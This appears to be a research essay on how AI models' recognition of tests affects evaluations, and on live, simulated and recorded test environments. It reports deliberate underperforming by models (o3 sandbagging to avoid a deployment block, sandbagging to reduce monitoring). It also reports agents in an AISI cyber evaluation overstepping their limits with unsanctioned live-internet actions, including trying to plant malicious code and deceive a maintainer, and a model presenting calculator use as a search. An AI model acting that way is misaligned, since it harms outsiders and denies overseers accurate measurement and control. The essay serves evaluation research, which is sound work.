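A model that recognises a test could get a lower capability score if it sandbags (deliberately underperforms), or a higher one if it cheats by exploiting what it knows about the test. Results about honesty or caution do not show that recognising a test changes how many problems a model can solve.

The clearest evidence of a loss comes from an artificial case. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya, describes a question-and-answer test in which o3 learned that it was being evaluated and that a high score would block its deployment. Nobody told it to underperform, yet the released version did so deliberately in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7% earlier in its training. This shows that a model may lower its score to avoid a consequence, but few tests include a stated penalty for doing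 well, so recognising an ordinary test may not be enough to make a model underperform.

Evaluators could also overcome underperformance at that rate fairly easily by repeating the test. If each run independently had a 10.8% chance of sandbagging, the chance of sandbagging in all five of five runs would be less than 1 in 60,000. Repetition would not help with a model that underperformed every time.

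Schoen and Nitishinskaya also looked at capability tests with hard engineering tasks. During part of o3's training, the rate of remarks about being in a test of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests but stayed at zero on capability tests. Broader reasoning about grading and oversight rose on both. So the model thought about how it would be scored on capability tests, but we can't tell from this whether its scores changed.

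Nguyen and colleagues measured a much larger loss when they told Llama 3.3-70B to sandbag. Its accuracy on 1,000 questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding a suffix about deployment to the prompt recovered 83% of the loss, while steering the model's activations recovered at most 25%. A cue about deployment can therefore largely undo an instruction to underperform, but the experiment is not evidence that the model would sandbag on its own after recognising a test.

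For the leading models, the effect of test recognition on capability scores is mostly a feared one. In its 2026 Risk Report, which Kumari describes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic says that models might recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. It also says that a model could sandbag to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce monitoring. The company wants to guard against these possibilities, but they are not measured losses.

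OpenAI warned in December, according to Infobae, that evaluation awareness could make it overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave in real use. That is a problem for tests of behaviour, but it does not directly concern what a model can do.

Commentary on GPT-6.2 Astra shows how easily evaluation awareness gets mixed up with sandbagging. OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness in the model than in GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi noted a slight fall on some biology tests and worried about sandbagging. Both observations are compatible with sandbagging, but a slight fall has many other possible causes.

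A direct test would give a model the same problems in an obvious exam and in a convincing work setting, with the same tools, token budget and scoring. Even then, the score could change because of the wording alone, as it can with any prompt. Evaluators would need to use several versions of each setting and measure how often the model recognised each one as a test.

### The cost of a live environment: July 2026

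An evaluator can remove many signs of simulation by connecting the model to real systems, but the model's mistakes then affect real people. In the cyber tests described in its *Incident Report*, the UK's AISI gave agents open internet access so they could download tools. It also had the developers' cyber filters switched off to measure the most the models could do.

On 28 July 2026, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun on 25 July. The evaluation had tested seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks. In 10 of these runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations.

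| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

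The rate of nine runs out of 43 is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained activity, and later agents found and reused material that an earlier one had left online. Open internet access therefore linked runs that an evaluator would normally treat as independent. The public also cannot use these models in the configurations that AISI tested.

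AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to the agents' persistence at the task. Errors in some task prompts led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents also overstepped in some runs where they had what they needed. Nobody had told them not to act against outsiders, and no system monitored the evaluation as it ran.

AISI cannot yet say when the agents understood that their actions were real, and its evidence is mixed. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it believes that actions in a simulation have no consequences. A model that mistakes a live environment for a simulation could do real damage.

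The institute now requires evaluators to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is adding detailed network controls to its cyber tests, monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. Tighter controls could lower the score of an agent that legitimately needs something online, but evaluators can reduce this problem by supplying the tools it needs in advance.

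### Live, simulated and recorded environments

Replaying recorded conversations can make a test realistic without live actions. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes removing identifying details and the last response from past ChatGPT conversations, then having a new model write a replacement response. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost 100% of traditional tests such as SWE-Bench.

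Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared forecasts from simulated deployment with what happened after release. Where the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulated deployment predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, it was more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model for only 11 of 20 types of misbehaviour.

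The largest error was in forecasting how often GPT-5.4 would use a browser tool as a calculator and present this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay environment and the real service, so a test needs realistic tools as well as realistic conversations.

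Replaying an agent's work is harder because its commands could alter live systems, so OpenAI had another model simulate the tool responses. At first, a program comparing simulated runs with real ones labelled the simulated run as real only 11.6% of the time. When the simulating model could consult the original files and records of earlier tool calls, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

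The three kinds of environment support different conclusions:

| Environment | Good evidence of | Weak evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Live | What an agent can do to real systems, and how people respond | How often it would do so, since conditions change and runs can affect each other |
| Simulated | Whether a model can complete a known task under repeatable conditions | Success against defences that the simulation leaves out, or behaviour when the model suspects no test |
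| Recorded | How often common behaviours will occur in situations like past ones | Rare behaviours, long sequences of actions and new kinds of use |

OpenAI's replay method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and it generates only one new response per conversation. It is also a poor way to find the limits of a model's abilities, because ordinary users rarely set the hardest tasks and their conversations have no reference answers for grading.

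For dangerous capabilities, a sealed simulation is usually the better starting point. Evaluators can make it more convincing with recorded material, as Anthropic does when it bases test scenarios on real internal transcripts. A live test is worth the added risk only when the claim being tested depends on something the simulation cannot reproduce, such as how real people respond, and the evaluator can stop the agent before it harms them.
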